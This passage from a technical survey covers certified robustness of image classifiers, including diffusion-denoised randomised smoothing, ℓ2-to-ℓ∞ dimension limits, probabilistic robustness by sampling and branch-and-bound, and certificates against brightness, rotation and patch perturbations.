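Carlini and colleagues run the diffusion model only once per noisy copy. When it generates images, the model runs for hundreds of steps, each of which removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise. Denoising the copies this way gave sharper images, but the classifier recognised them less often, because each addition of noise destroys information about the original and the model replaces it with invented detail. A sampler that adds no fresh noise avoids this problem and, on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per image.

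A diffusion model denoises images better in a single step than a network trained only for that task. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labelled 72.3% of the images denoised by a diffusion model trained at all noise levels, compared with 60.1% for a denoiser trained only at that level.

Under heavy noise, even a single denoising step can turn a blurred object into one of another class, and the classifier then returns the wrong label with high confidence. This may be why the method certified only 13.1% of ImageNet images at radius 3, compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained network.

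The remedy has been to adapt the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's own confidence to spot denoised images with invented content, and fine-tunes only on images that help. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, start from a simple identity. If z is the noise actually added, in units of σ, and ẑ is the diffusion model's estimate of it, then

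denoised image = x + σ(z − ẑ)

The classifier's input is therefore the original image plus the error in the noise estimate, multiplied by σ. The method draws random noise, adjusts it by gradient ascent to increase the classifier's loss on the denoised image, and then trains the classifier on that image. One gradient step was enough for most of the experiments.

All the percentages in the table are for ImageNet, and the clean accuracy is that of the model used at radius 1.

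| Base model | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 57 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Custom denoiser, frozen classifier (*Denoised Smoothing*) | 38 | 33 | 14 | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, frozen classifier (Carlini and colleagues) | 77.1 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Same approach, classifier fine-tuned on denoised images (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 76 | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
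| Same approach, classifier fine-tuned on adjusted noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

The last two rows are based on only 100 test images, whereas Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000. The gain from 59% to 64% at radius 1 therefore amounts to five images, and given sampling error alone, the true value behind the 64% could be anywhere from about 54% to 73%. The two groups' figures also differ because Hedayatnia and colleagues used a smaller classifier, with 87 million parameters, and did not test σ = 0.25, which suits small radii best. In their setup, the frozen classifier reached 62% at radius 0.5, so the adjusted noise helps more than a comparison with 71.1% suggests.

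Certifying a single image takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues' combined model processes 825 noisy images per second on an A100 GPU, so a certificate with 100,000 samples takes about two minutes. For ImageNet, they report 1.5 seconds per image, in batches of 32. At that rate, the 10,000 samples for one certificate would take more than four hours on one GPU, or about eight minutes if 1.5 seconds is really the time for a whole batch.

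### Smoothing and Lipschitz networks at the same radius

Radius 1 is the natural choice for comparing smoothing with networks that are Lipschitz by design, because Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt for that radius. At this radius, LipNeXt with two billion parameters certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images and correctly classifies 41.0% of unaltered ones. The diffusion-based classifiers certify between 54% and 64% and correctly classify at least 76% of unaltered images.

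Extra data explains part of this gap. Carlini and colleagues' classifier was trained on a larger collection of images than ImageNet, while LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet. But Cohen and colleagues' much smaller ResNet-50 certified 37% in 2019 with no extra data. Smoothing also leads on CIFAR-10, where a smoothed classifier trained without outside data certifies 63.8% of images at radius 0.5, while the largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255, or about 0.42.

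A likely reason is that LipNeXt enforces the sensitivity limit in every layer, which constrains everything the network learns, while smoothing imposes the limit afterwards through averaging. The base model in smoothing can therefore be arbitrarily steep between one noisy copy of the input and the next.

A smoothing certificate gives a weaker guarantee than a LipNeXt certificate, which is deterministic and takes one pass through the network. The smoothing certificate has a small chance of being invalid, and it applies to an exact vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, which a deployed program can only approximate. Each of Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet certificates took 10,000 passes through two networks. That is practical for an offline audit, but a car processing many camera frames per second could at most use the shorter prediction procedure, which gives no certificate for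 the current frame.

### The dimension barrier

All of these radii are in the ℓ2 norm, but many attacks use the ℓ∞ norm. A change of r in every one of d values has an ℓ2 length of r√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius only

R / √d

For a 224-by-224 colour image, √d is 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/388, or about 0.66/255, which is less than one brightness step. The guaranteed radius also shrinks with dimension in every ℓq norm with q above 2. The ℓq norm adds up the q-th powers of the changes and takes the q-th root, and an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓq radius of R / d^(1/2 − 1/q). For q = 4 and the same image, this is about a twentieth of R.

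Covering the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on such an image would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2. Pixel values range only from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so this much noise would obscure most of the photograph.

At small limits the conversion still gives useful results. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 56% of their ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, which covers an ℓ∞ radius of 0.99/255. Interval training had certified only 6.1% at 1/255, on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, with only 3,072 values per image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255. The smoothed classifier that certifies 63.8% at that radius comes close to AD-CERT's 65.1% at 2/255 and has higher clean accuracy, at 85.9% compared with 79.2%. At 8/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, certified training reaches about 36%, compared with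 18.7% at radius 1.75 for the best smoothed classifier that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested in 2022.

Cohen and colleagues give a reason to expect larger certified ℓ2 radii on larger images. Shrinking a 224-by-224 image to 56 by 56 averages each block of 16 pixels into one, which cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter. The larger image can therefore tolerate four times as much noise before its contents disappear. The ℓ2 radius and √d both grow fourfold, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. This works only if the classifier needs no more detail than the small image holds. In practice, researchers use σ between 0.25 and 1 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the certified ℓ2 radii are similar.

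*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites five papers that prove the barrier for certificates of this kind. For Gaussian noise, the barrier follows from the tightness of Cohen and colleagues' result, because the half-space model rules out certifying any region that extends beyond the ℓ2 ball in any direction. The barrier limits only what the vote can prove, so a particular smoothed classifier may be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. Proving more requires information about the base model beyond its vote under one kind of noise.

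### Sampling twice

Li and colleagues get that information from a second sample with a different noise distribution. Suppose the base model is right on 60% of noisy copies. In the worst case, it is right only on a half-space whose boundary is 0.25σ from the input, and it makes mistakes about as often on the shorter half of the noise vectors as on the longer half. If a second sample, drawn only from the shorter half, contains no mistakes, the base model cannot be this worst case. The certificate then has to cover only less harmful models, so the radius grows.

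They prove that the gain can be large enough to overcome the barrier. If the base model makes no mistakes on noise below a certain length (the median, for example), the certified ℓ2 radius is at least

0.02σ√d

for sufficiently large d. This corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ for images of any size, or about 2.5/255 at σ = 0.5.

The proof also needs different noise. Gaussian vectors in high dimensions almost all have nearly the same length, close to σ√d. Li and colleagues use a "generalised Gaussian" that multiplies the density by ‖z‖^(−2k), which spreads the lengths out. The theorem holds when k is close to d/2. They also prove that if k is not close enough to d/2, no certification method can guarantee growth proportional to √d.

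The practical gain is much smaller, because no finite sample can show that the base model never errs on short noise. The method must therefore allow for a small error rate, which in the simulations quickly suppressed the growth with dimension. With 50,000 samples from each distribution, double sampling raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2 from 13.7% to 18.7% for a network trained on noisy images, and from 19.1% to 22.6% for a better-trained one. The single-sample method used all 100,000 samples for its one estimate, so the comparison is fair. However, both methods used generalised Gaussian noise, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training does as well or slightly better. The diffusion-based classifiers have since reached 29.5% and 40% at this radius.

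They suspect that training is part of the problem, since existing methods suit the single-sample certificate. When they applied double sampling to a network trained with ordinary Gaussian noise, the certified radius roughly doubled, but it was smaller to begin with.

Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, varied the exponent in the noise density, which is 2 for a Gaussian. This made almost no difference to the certified radius for ordinary Gaussian noise, but it raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 6.4 points for generalised Gaussian noise with double sampling. Lower exponents were better when the base model made almost no mistakes on short noise vectors. Real networks make some, so higher exponents were better for them.

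### Noise that depends on the input

Another proposal is to choose the noise level σ separately for each input, with more noise for images far from any decision boundary and less for those close to one. The obvious version is unsound because the proof assumes the same noise at x and x + δ, but an attacker who changes the input can also change σ.

High dimension makes this worse. On a full-sized ImageNet photograph with σ = 0.5, the noise vector has an average length of 194, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. Raising σ by 1% adds 1.9 to the length, more than five standard deviations, so the two noise levels rarely produce vectors of the same length. A base model could be right at the lengths typical of one level and wrong at those typical of the other, and the certificate has to cover this case. A sound method must therefore keep σ constant to within a fraction of a percent across the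 certified ball, so it can adapt σ to the input only slightly.

Noise levels that differ between parts of the input do not have this problem if the designer fixes them in advance. A system with a camera and a LiDAR, for instance, can add a different amount of noise to each sensor's data, because an attacker cannot change the noise levels by altering the data.

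## Guarantees for most of a region

Probabilistic robustness, unlike smoothing, concerns the original network, but it covers only most of the region. A network F is probabilistically robust at x₀, with tolerance α, if

P(F(x) = F(x₀)) ≥ 1 − α, with x drawn from D

where D is a stated distribution over the perturbation region.

The two-input network from the earlier sections changes its answer at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.75 from (1, 0), so no method can certify a radius of 1 there. But the failures are confined to a patch at the edge of the square of points within that radius. If x is drawn uniformly from this square, the network fails with probability 3/64, or about 4.7%, so it is probabilistically robust for any α above 3/64.

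One way to establish such a statement is to analyse the network's weights and compute the probability, or firm bounds on it. The other is to run the network on random inputs and count failures, which gives a PAC guarantee with confidence 1 − β. Analysis avoids the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but it needs access to the network's internal values. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason analysis does not scale to large networks.

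### Counting samples

Suppose a network fails on at least a share α of inputs. One random input then passes with probability at most 1 − α, and N independent inputs all pass with probability at most (1 − α)^N. If this number is no more than β, a run of N samples without a failure shows, with confidence 1 − β, that the failure rate is below α. The required number is

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − α)

If a network passes on 459 inputs drawn independently at random from the region, with no failures, then its failure rate there is below 1% with 99% confidence. The number of samples required does not depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels.

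Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra samples than lowering the failure rate. Going from 99% to 99.9999% confidence triples the count from 459 to 1,375, while lowering the failure rate to 0.1% multiplies it by ten, to 4,603. A tester who wants to allow one failure must decide this in advance and draw 662 samples instead of 459. Repeating the test until a run has no failures would invalidate the guarantee.

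A failure rate that sounds low may still be too high. A camera that takes 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a rate of 0.1% would mean about 108 errors an hour. Showing that a network fails less than once in 1,000 hours would take almost 500 million samples without a failure, and the result would hold only for the scene tested.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach, which comes from control engineering, extends the basic count from yes-or-no questions to numbers that the tester fits to the samples. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (2021) describes the general form, an optimisation problem with one constraint for every possible input. The tester imposes only the constraints from N random inputs, and a theorem limits the probability that the solution violates the constraint from a new random input. The constraints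 must be convex in the fitted numbers but need not be convex in the input, so the network can be arbitrarily irregular.

In the simplest case, t is the smallest margin among the sampled inputs. With 459 samples, we can be 99% confident that at least 99% of all inputs have a margin of t or more. This could be false only if no sample fell among the 1% of inputs with the lowest margins, which has probability 0.99^459, or just under 1%. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) uses the same approach to put a lower bound on a network's robustness to random noise.

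Fitting more numbers takes more samples. With m fitted numbers, N is large enough if

Σ_{i<m} C(N, i) αⁱ(1 − α)^(N−i) ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N. For m = 1 this is the basic count again, but for large m it requires slightly more than m/α samples. A linear model of the margin, with a coefficient for each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph, would need about 15 million samples at α = 1%. The approach therefore depends on the input dimension after all if the fitted model does.

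### Estimating rare failures

When failures are very rare, ordinary sampling spends almost all its effort on inputs that pass. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, instead adapted multilevel splitting, a method from 1951 that breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones:

1. Draw a set of random inputs and find the level that the lowest tenth of their margins fall below.
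2. Discard the other inputs and copy the survivors until the set is back to its original size.
3. Move each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its margin back above the level. The acceptance rule keeps the copies distributed like random inputs below that level.
4. Find the level for the lowest tenth of the new set, and repeat until the level reaches zero, where failures begin.

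Each stage but the last multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, and the last multiplies it by the share of the set that has failed. Estimating a failure probability of one in ten billion therefore takes about ten stages, whereas ordinary sampling would need around ten billion inputs to find one failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that researchers have also used the method to estimate how often driving policies fail.

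The procedure would run forever if the network never failed, so Webb and colleagues stop it once the estimate drops below a chosen threshold and report zero. Any failure it finds is a real counterexample. But its estimate lacks the firm confidence level of the 459-sample rule, because the copies are not independent and their small steps may never reach an isolated pocket of failures.

### Computing the probability

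Bound propagation can turn a partial proof into a lower bound on the probability that a network keeps its answer. For the two-input network, linear bounds gave m ≥ 2x₁ − 0.5. This lower bound is positive wherever x₁ exceeds 0.25, which is 87.5% of the square of radius 1. The network therefore keeps its answer with a probability of at least 87.5%, and the true probability is 95.3%.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) tightens the lower and upper bounds on the probability that a property holds by splitting the input region into boxes. Linear bounds on the network can prove that the property holds throughout a box or fails throughout it. The algorithm splits the undecided boxes again, starting with the most probable. The lower bound is the total probability of the boxes where the property is proven to hold, and the upper bound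 is 1 minus the total probability of the boxes where it is proven to fail. Both bounds are valid whenever the algorithm stops, and they converge to the true probability if inputs exactly on the boundary between satisfying and violating the property have zero probability.

One test bounded how often an aircraft collision-avoidance network violates a safety property, using a desktop computer without a GPU. After ten seconds the bounds on the violation rate were 0.17% and 2.92%, and after an hour they were 1.12% and 1.75%. An earlier tool had taken almost nine hours to compute the exact rate, 1.43%. Testing 100,000 random inputs would estimate the rate to within about 0.12 percentage points with 99.9% confidence, and a network with 300 ReLUs can process that many in seconds. On this problem, an hour of analysis therefore gives guaranteed bounds, but a wider range than sampling.

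The main obstacle is the number of inputs. Boetius and colleagues also checked whether networks that predict income from census data treat men and women alike. The algorithm took less than 30 minutes with seven input variables but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. Widening a four-variable network to 10,000 neurons made little difference, perhaps because the larger networks' decision boundaries were no more complicated. Computing the exact probability is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT problem, whereas ordinary verification is comparable to deciding whether a solution exists.

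*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on ReLUs, as the leading ordinary verifiers do, instead of on inputs. In the two-input example, this gives three cases, one with both units on and two with only one on. The margin is linear in each case, and each contributes 1/64 to the failure probability, for an exact total of 3/64. The method did better than earlier analytical ones on networks with medium to large numbers of inputs. But the cases are no longer boxes, so their probabilities are harder to compute. For some distributions, Wang and Tsiotras suggest estimating them by sampling, which would bring back the sampling error that analysis is meant to avoid.

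A third option is to use samples to decide where to divide the region. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, do this by sampling near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. They tested the method on the collision-avoidance networks and a rocket-landing controller, which also have few inputs.

### Most images instead of most perturbations

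All of these methods draw random perturbations of one input, whereas *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) draws random images and checks the whole ball around each. For every image, it records the network's confidence in its prediction and the distance to the nearest differently classified point. The resulting curve gives a robust distance ρ for each confidence level κ. Among images with a confidence of at least κ, only a small share should have a counterexample closer than ρ.

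The guarantee has to hold for every point on the curve at once, so the sample must be an "ε-net", which contains at least one point from every region of a given shape whose probability exceeds a given threshold. The regions here are corners of a two-dimensional plot of distance against confidence, so the sample size doesn't depend on the image size. Suppose that at least 1% of images reach confidence κ, and that the net contains a point from every corner with a probability of at least 0.01%. If the sample contains no counterexample, the share of exceptions among those images is below 0.01% / 1%, or 1%. To be 99% sure of getting such a net takes 989,534 images, about 19 times as many as for a single pair of κ and ρ fixed in advance.

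Blohm and colleagues ran the procedure 230 times on 40 networks and compared the curves with unseen test images. In 211 runs, the test images were consistent with the guarantee. A run on the largest network, which has 9.5 million parameters, took 39 minutes with ordinary training and about five hours with adversarial training.

Those runs measured distance with an attack, which can miss closer counterexamples, so they guarantee only that this attack rarely succeeds within ρ. Other runs used linear bounds, which give a distance within which no counterexample exists. Checking a digit classifier with 1.7 million parameters this way took about four hours, using 31,635 images and a tolerance of 5%. For most images, the resulting guarantee covers every perturbation in the ball, including one chosen by an attacker, as long as the attacker cannot also choose the image.

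Both versions assume that the sample comes from the same distribution as future images. Blohm and colleagues did not have a million fresh images, so they added noise to validation images, and they suggest this as one reason for the 19 inconsistent runs. They also prove how the bound weakens. If the two distributions disagree by up to Λ on the probability of any event, the 1% bound becomes

(0.01% + Λ) / (1% − Λ)

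This is 12% for Λ = 0.1%. For Λ = 0.5% it exceeds 100%, so the guarantee is empty.

### Random noise and attackers

Sampling can miss a failure that an attacker would find at once. Take an ℓ2 ball of radius R around a photograph with d = 150,528 values, and suppose that a flat decision boundary passes at a distance of only 0.1R. Every point of the ball beyond the boundary also lies in a smaller ball, which is centred on the nearest boundary point and has radius √(1 − 0.1²) · R. The share of the original ball that lies beyond the boundary is therefore at most

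(1 − 0.01)^(d/2) = 0.99^75,264 < e^(−750)

This is less than one part in 10^325, so no feasible number of random samples would contain a failure. But an attacker who has the network's gradient can cross the boundary using a tenth of the allowed change.

The reason is that a random perturbation spreads its length over all dimensions. Its component in any one direction is typically about R/√d, or R/388, while the boundary is 39 times that far from the photograph. If the boundary is flat, 459 samples without a failure show only that it is at least 2.33R/388 from the photograph, about 0.6% of the radius tested. This is the smoothing formula with σ = R/√d. Multilevel splitting could in principle reach the failures in about 330 stages, because it moves toward smaller margins, much as an attack does.

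Trained networks show the same gap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255. On images it classified correctly, the network kept the right answer for 97.2% of uniformly random perturbations, but it misclassified every image under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

Defenders of probabilistic robustness do not dispute this gap, but argue that many systems face no attacker. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) calls worst-case definitions too strong for practical networks, because real inputs come from distributions that nobody has chosen to cause harm. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in a self-driving car's path. Such a network will almost certainly have some counterexamples, so the manufacturer learns little from a verifier's "not robust"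 result, but can compare a failure rate with an acceptable level of risk. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that learning to resist every perturbation can require arbitrarily many more training examples than ordinary learning, while learning to resist most of them does not.

These arguments are sound for noise from a sensor's electronics, vibration or temperature changes, provided the tolerance is low enough for the number of inputs the system will process. They fail when an attacker can choose the input. Even an unskilled attacker who only adds random noise can keep trying. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

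### Choosing the distribution

The failure rate depends on D, which researchers usually choose for convenience. Wang and colleagues note that they mostly use uniform or Gaussian noise, although real noise can depend on the image. For instance, dark areas of a photograph are often noisier, and motion blur depends on how fast an object moves. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) adjusts the noise to the data in a simple way, by scaling it to the spread of each numerical feature and leaving categories such as sex unchanged.

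In 150,528 dimensions, all but about three in ten million points sampled uniformly from an ℓ2 ball also lie in the outermost 0.01% of its radius. A test with uniform samples therefore covers only perturbations of almost exactly the maximum size. Its result does not carry over to weaker noise, which needs a separate test at each strength.

Wang and colleagues propose searching for the worst distribution of perturbations in a permitted set. If the set includes distributions that put all their weight on one perturbation, chosen separately for each image, the result is worst-case robustness. Narrower sets give a measure between average-case and worst-case robustness. With mixtures of a few Gaussians, set for each image by a small network, the CIFAR-10 network's score fell to 76.3%, from 97.2% under uniform noise.

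This estimate, which they call conservative, is not a lower bound, because the search can miss worse distributions, as it did in their experiments. Noise that can adapt to the image should be at least as harmful as noise that cannot, but the search found image-dependent noise that left the network 84.2% correct and image-independent noise that left it 73.3% correct.

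## Which changes the region contains

Most certificates described so far cover a norm ball, which lets every pixel change independently by a small amount. Sensor noise behaves roughly like this, but many other changes do not. A cloud darkens all pixels together, a loose mounting rotates the whole image, and a sticker replaces a few pixels completely. The table compares the perturbation regions for a 224-by-224 colour image x₀.

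| Change | Images in the region | Numbers free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pixel changes | all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε | 150,528 |
| Brightness | x₀ + b, with b between −β and β | 1 |
| Contrast | μ + c(x₀ − μ), with c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ and a fixed grey level μ | 1 |
| Gaussian blur | x₀ averaged over a bell-shaped neighbourhood of limited width | 1 |
| Rotation | x₀ turned by an angle θ within a given range | 1 |
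| Patch | x₀ with any content in one square covering 2% of it | about 3,000, plus the position |

### Brightness and contrast

A brightness change adds the same number b to every pixel value, so the changes with |b| ≤ β form a straight line segment through the original image. The segment joins two opposite corners of the ℓ∞ ball of radius β. A certificate for the ball also covers the segment, but the network may be robust along a much longer segment.

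The two-input network from the earlier sections is an extreme case. Changing the brightness of the input (1, 0) by b gives (1 + b, b), so a₁ = 1 + 2b, while a₂ stays at 1 because the two changes cancel. The margin is ReLU(1 + 2b) + 0.5, which never falls below 0.5. No brightness change alters the answer, although independent changes to the two inputs can alter it once they reach 0.75.

The same cancellation occurs in larger networks. If the margin is linear with weights w, independent changes of up to ε per pixel can lower it by at most ε · Σ|wᵢ|, while a uniform brightness change of up to β can lower it by at most β · |Σwᵢ|. With d weights of equal size and random signs, |Σwᵢ| is typically about √d times smaller than Σ|wᵢ|, or about 32 times smaller for a 32 by 32 greyscale image.

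In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) verified a prototype Airbus classifier with about 8,000 ReLUs. They encoded the brightness change b as one extra input, connected to every pixel with a weight of 1, so that an ordinary verifier could handle the problem. They tested noise of up to 0.2 and brightness changes of up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because a proof at one size also covers all smaller sizes, and a counterexample at one size also rules out robustness at all larger ones, they could infer 59% of the results without running the verifier. Verification still timed out on 48 of the 1,145 images, with a limit of 80 hours per image.

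In tests, the classifier was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness changes. When both perturbations have the same maximum size, it must be at least as vulnerable to noise, because the allowed noise perturbations include every allowed brightness change. The useful information is how much the vulnerability differs and whether the perturbation sizes tested match conditions on a runway.

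### Enclosing the rotated images

Rotated images lie on a curve instead of a straight line. Each pixel of the rotated image takes its value from a point in the original. This point usually falls between pixels, so bilinear interpolation computes the value as a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. As the angle changes, the point moves from one group of four pixels to the next, and the value rises and falls irregularly. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that geometric transformations, unlike noise and patches, do not translate directly into limits on each pixel.

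A tool called DeepG computes such limits. For each pixel, it finds a lower line Aθ + B in three steps:

1. It computes the pixel's value at a sample of angles and finds the line that lies below all these values and as close to them as possible on average.
2. It bounds how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change, which gives a Lipschitz constant L.
3. It divides the range of angles into intervals. In an interval of width w, the gap can fall at most Lw/2 below its value at the midpoint. If the gap might become negative anywhere, DeepG lowers the line enough to prevent this.

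The same procedure gives an upper line. The region between the lines contains every rotated image, and a verifier such as CROWN can propagate this region through the network. Because the lines depend on θ, the verifier keeps some information about how the pixels change together.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, rebuilt this method to run on a GPU and called the new version Super-DeepG. In the first step, DeepG solves a linear program for every pixel. Super-DeepG instead uses a formula to find the best line through each sampled value and keeps the best of these. This works because the best line must touch at least one sampled value, since otherwise it could be moved up. In the third step, DeepG repeatedly splits the interval with the lowest bound, while Super-DeepG uses equal intervals from the start. If the gap changes by at most 0.5 per degree,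 dividing one degree into 250 intervals lowers the line by at most 0.001 more than necessary.

On handwritten digits rotated by up to 30° either way, Super-DeepG and DeepG both certified 98 of 100 images, every image the network classified correctly. Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds per image and DeepG took 211 seconds. Part of the difference is hardware, since DeepG cannot use a GPU and ran on a 20-core processor. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10°, both certified 65 of 100 images. Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds per image and DeepG took 40 minutes.

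These results also depend on splitting the range of angles and certifying each piece separately. With 6° pieces, Super-DeepG certified only 86 of the digits. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) encloses the curve more tightly, with several linear segments per pixel, and certified 91 with 6° pieces. It took 28 seconds per image, however, so many narrow pieces with simple bounds worked better. A range of 60° needs only 60 one-degree pieces, but splitting a ball in thousands of dimensions this finely would be impossible.

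Larger images remain difficult to certify. Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 TinyImageNet images for rotations of up to 5°, on a network with no special training for rotation.

### Smoothing over the transformation

Randomised smoothing can use random transformations instead of pixel noise. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) defines a smoothed classifier that returns the class the base model predicts most often under random transformations, such as changes in brightness. If an attacker adds α to the brightness and the smoothing adds a random b, the total change is α + b. The attack therefore only shifts the distribution of brightness levels, and the proof for pixel noise applies with one dimension instead of 150,528. The certified radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p), now measured in brightness. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is 0.64, more than half the range from black to white.

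The calculation assumes that pixel values can go below 0 and above 1. A real camera clips values to this range, which destroys detail that a later brightness change cannot restore.

Gaussian blurs combine in the same way, because blurring twice gives a single blur whose squared width is the sum of the two. Blur can only increase, which allows a larger radius. Suppose the random blur follows an exponential distribution with mean τ. An image that the attacker has already blurred by α never appears with less blur than that, so the worst base model is right on the less blurred copies and makes its mistakes on the others. Working this case out gives

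certified blur = −τ · ln(2(1 − p))

At p = 0.99 this is 3.9 standard deviations of the random blur, compared with 2.3 for Gaussian noise.

Two rotations do not combine exactly into one, because each interpolates the pixels again. Turning an image by 15° twice gives a slightly different image from turning it by 30° once. TSS therefore uses pixel noise for rotation. It rotates the image to many closely spaced angles and computes an ordinary ℓ2 certificate at each. If every image in between lies closer to one of these than the smallest certified radius, the certificates cover the whole range of angles.

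The interpolation error is the largest distance from any rotated image to the nearest sampled one. TSS bounds it with a second, finer grid of angles and a Lipschitz constant that covers the angles between grid points. This calculation doesn't involve the network, which TSS uses only to certify the sampled images. On CIFAR-10, the calculation took less than two seconds for 556 sampled angles with about 200 finer steps between neighbours.

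The table gives results for 500 ImageNet photographs. Without any attack, the ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly.

| Change | Range | Certified | Smoothed, under attack | Ordinary, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% of full scale | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur | squared width up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
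| Shift | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

A 40% brightness change has an ℓ2 length of about 155 on these images, while certified radii for pixel noise are around 1. The benefit is less clear for rotation and scaling, where certification relies on pixel noise. Under attack, the smoothed classifier was only 0.8 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one on rotation and 13.4 points less accurate on scaling, so the user mainly gains the proof of robustness.

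Robustness to blur can sometimes be certified without smoothing. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) notes that a blur that averages a square of pixels has finitely many possible sizes, so a verifier can try them all. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes a wildfire detection system with a blur formula too complicated for current verifiers. Its developers trained a small network that takes four numbers as input to approximate the formula, and placed it in front of the detector. The proof covers the approximation, whose error they consider negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

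### Patches

A patch attack can set the pixels in one small area to any values but cannot change the others. Even a small patch lies far outside the usual ℓ∞ balls, because it can turn a black pixel white. *PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced a defence that works with any image classifier and covers up the patch without being given its location.

One defense against adversarial patches uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies this defense to images of 32 by 32 pixels and patches of 5 by 5 pixels. For these sizes, a six-by-six grid of masks is enough, with each mask 9 pixels wide and offset 5 pixels from the next.

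To certify an image, the program checks that the classifier returns the correct class y under every single mask and every pair of masks, which takes 36 + 630 = 666 predictions. If an attacker adds a patch to a certified image, some mask K covers the patch, so any copy with K in place is the same as it would be without the patch, and the classifier returns y. If all 36 single-mask predictions agree, they therefore agree on y. If they disagree, the program adds every second mask to each copy with a minority label and accepts that label only if it never changes. A wrong label always changes when K is the second mask, so the program rejects it. If y is a minority label, it stays the same under every second mask on the copy with K, and the program returns it. Otherwise y is the majority label, which the program returns by default.

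The guarantee is deterministic and holds wherever the patch is placed and whatever it contains. On ImageNet, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against square patches covering 2% of the image.

On German traffic signs, however, the defence certified only 4.8% of images when the network was an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. Masks can hide the small symbol in the centre that distinguishes one sign from another. For a smaller network, a mask near the border caused errors on about 3% of images, while each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. The defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs for that network.

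Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on images covered by pairs of these masks, with extra weight on the central ones. This raised the ResNet-50's certified accuracy to 60.0% but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 96.1% to 93.7% with the defence running. The remaining failures are partly due to how much of the image two masks can hide. The patch covers 2.4% of the image, but the classifier may have to recognise the sign with almost 18% hidden. If the digits are completely hidden, it needs other cues to answer correctly, and these may not be reliable outside the dataset.

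### Working back from the output

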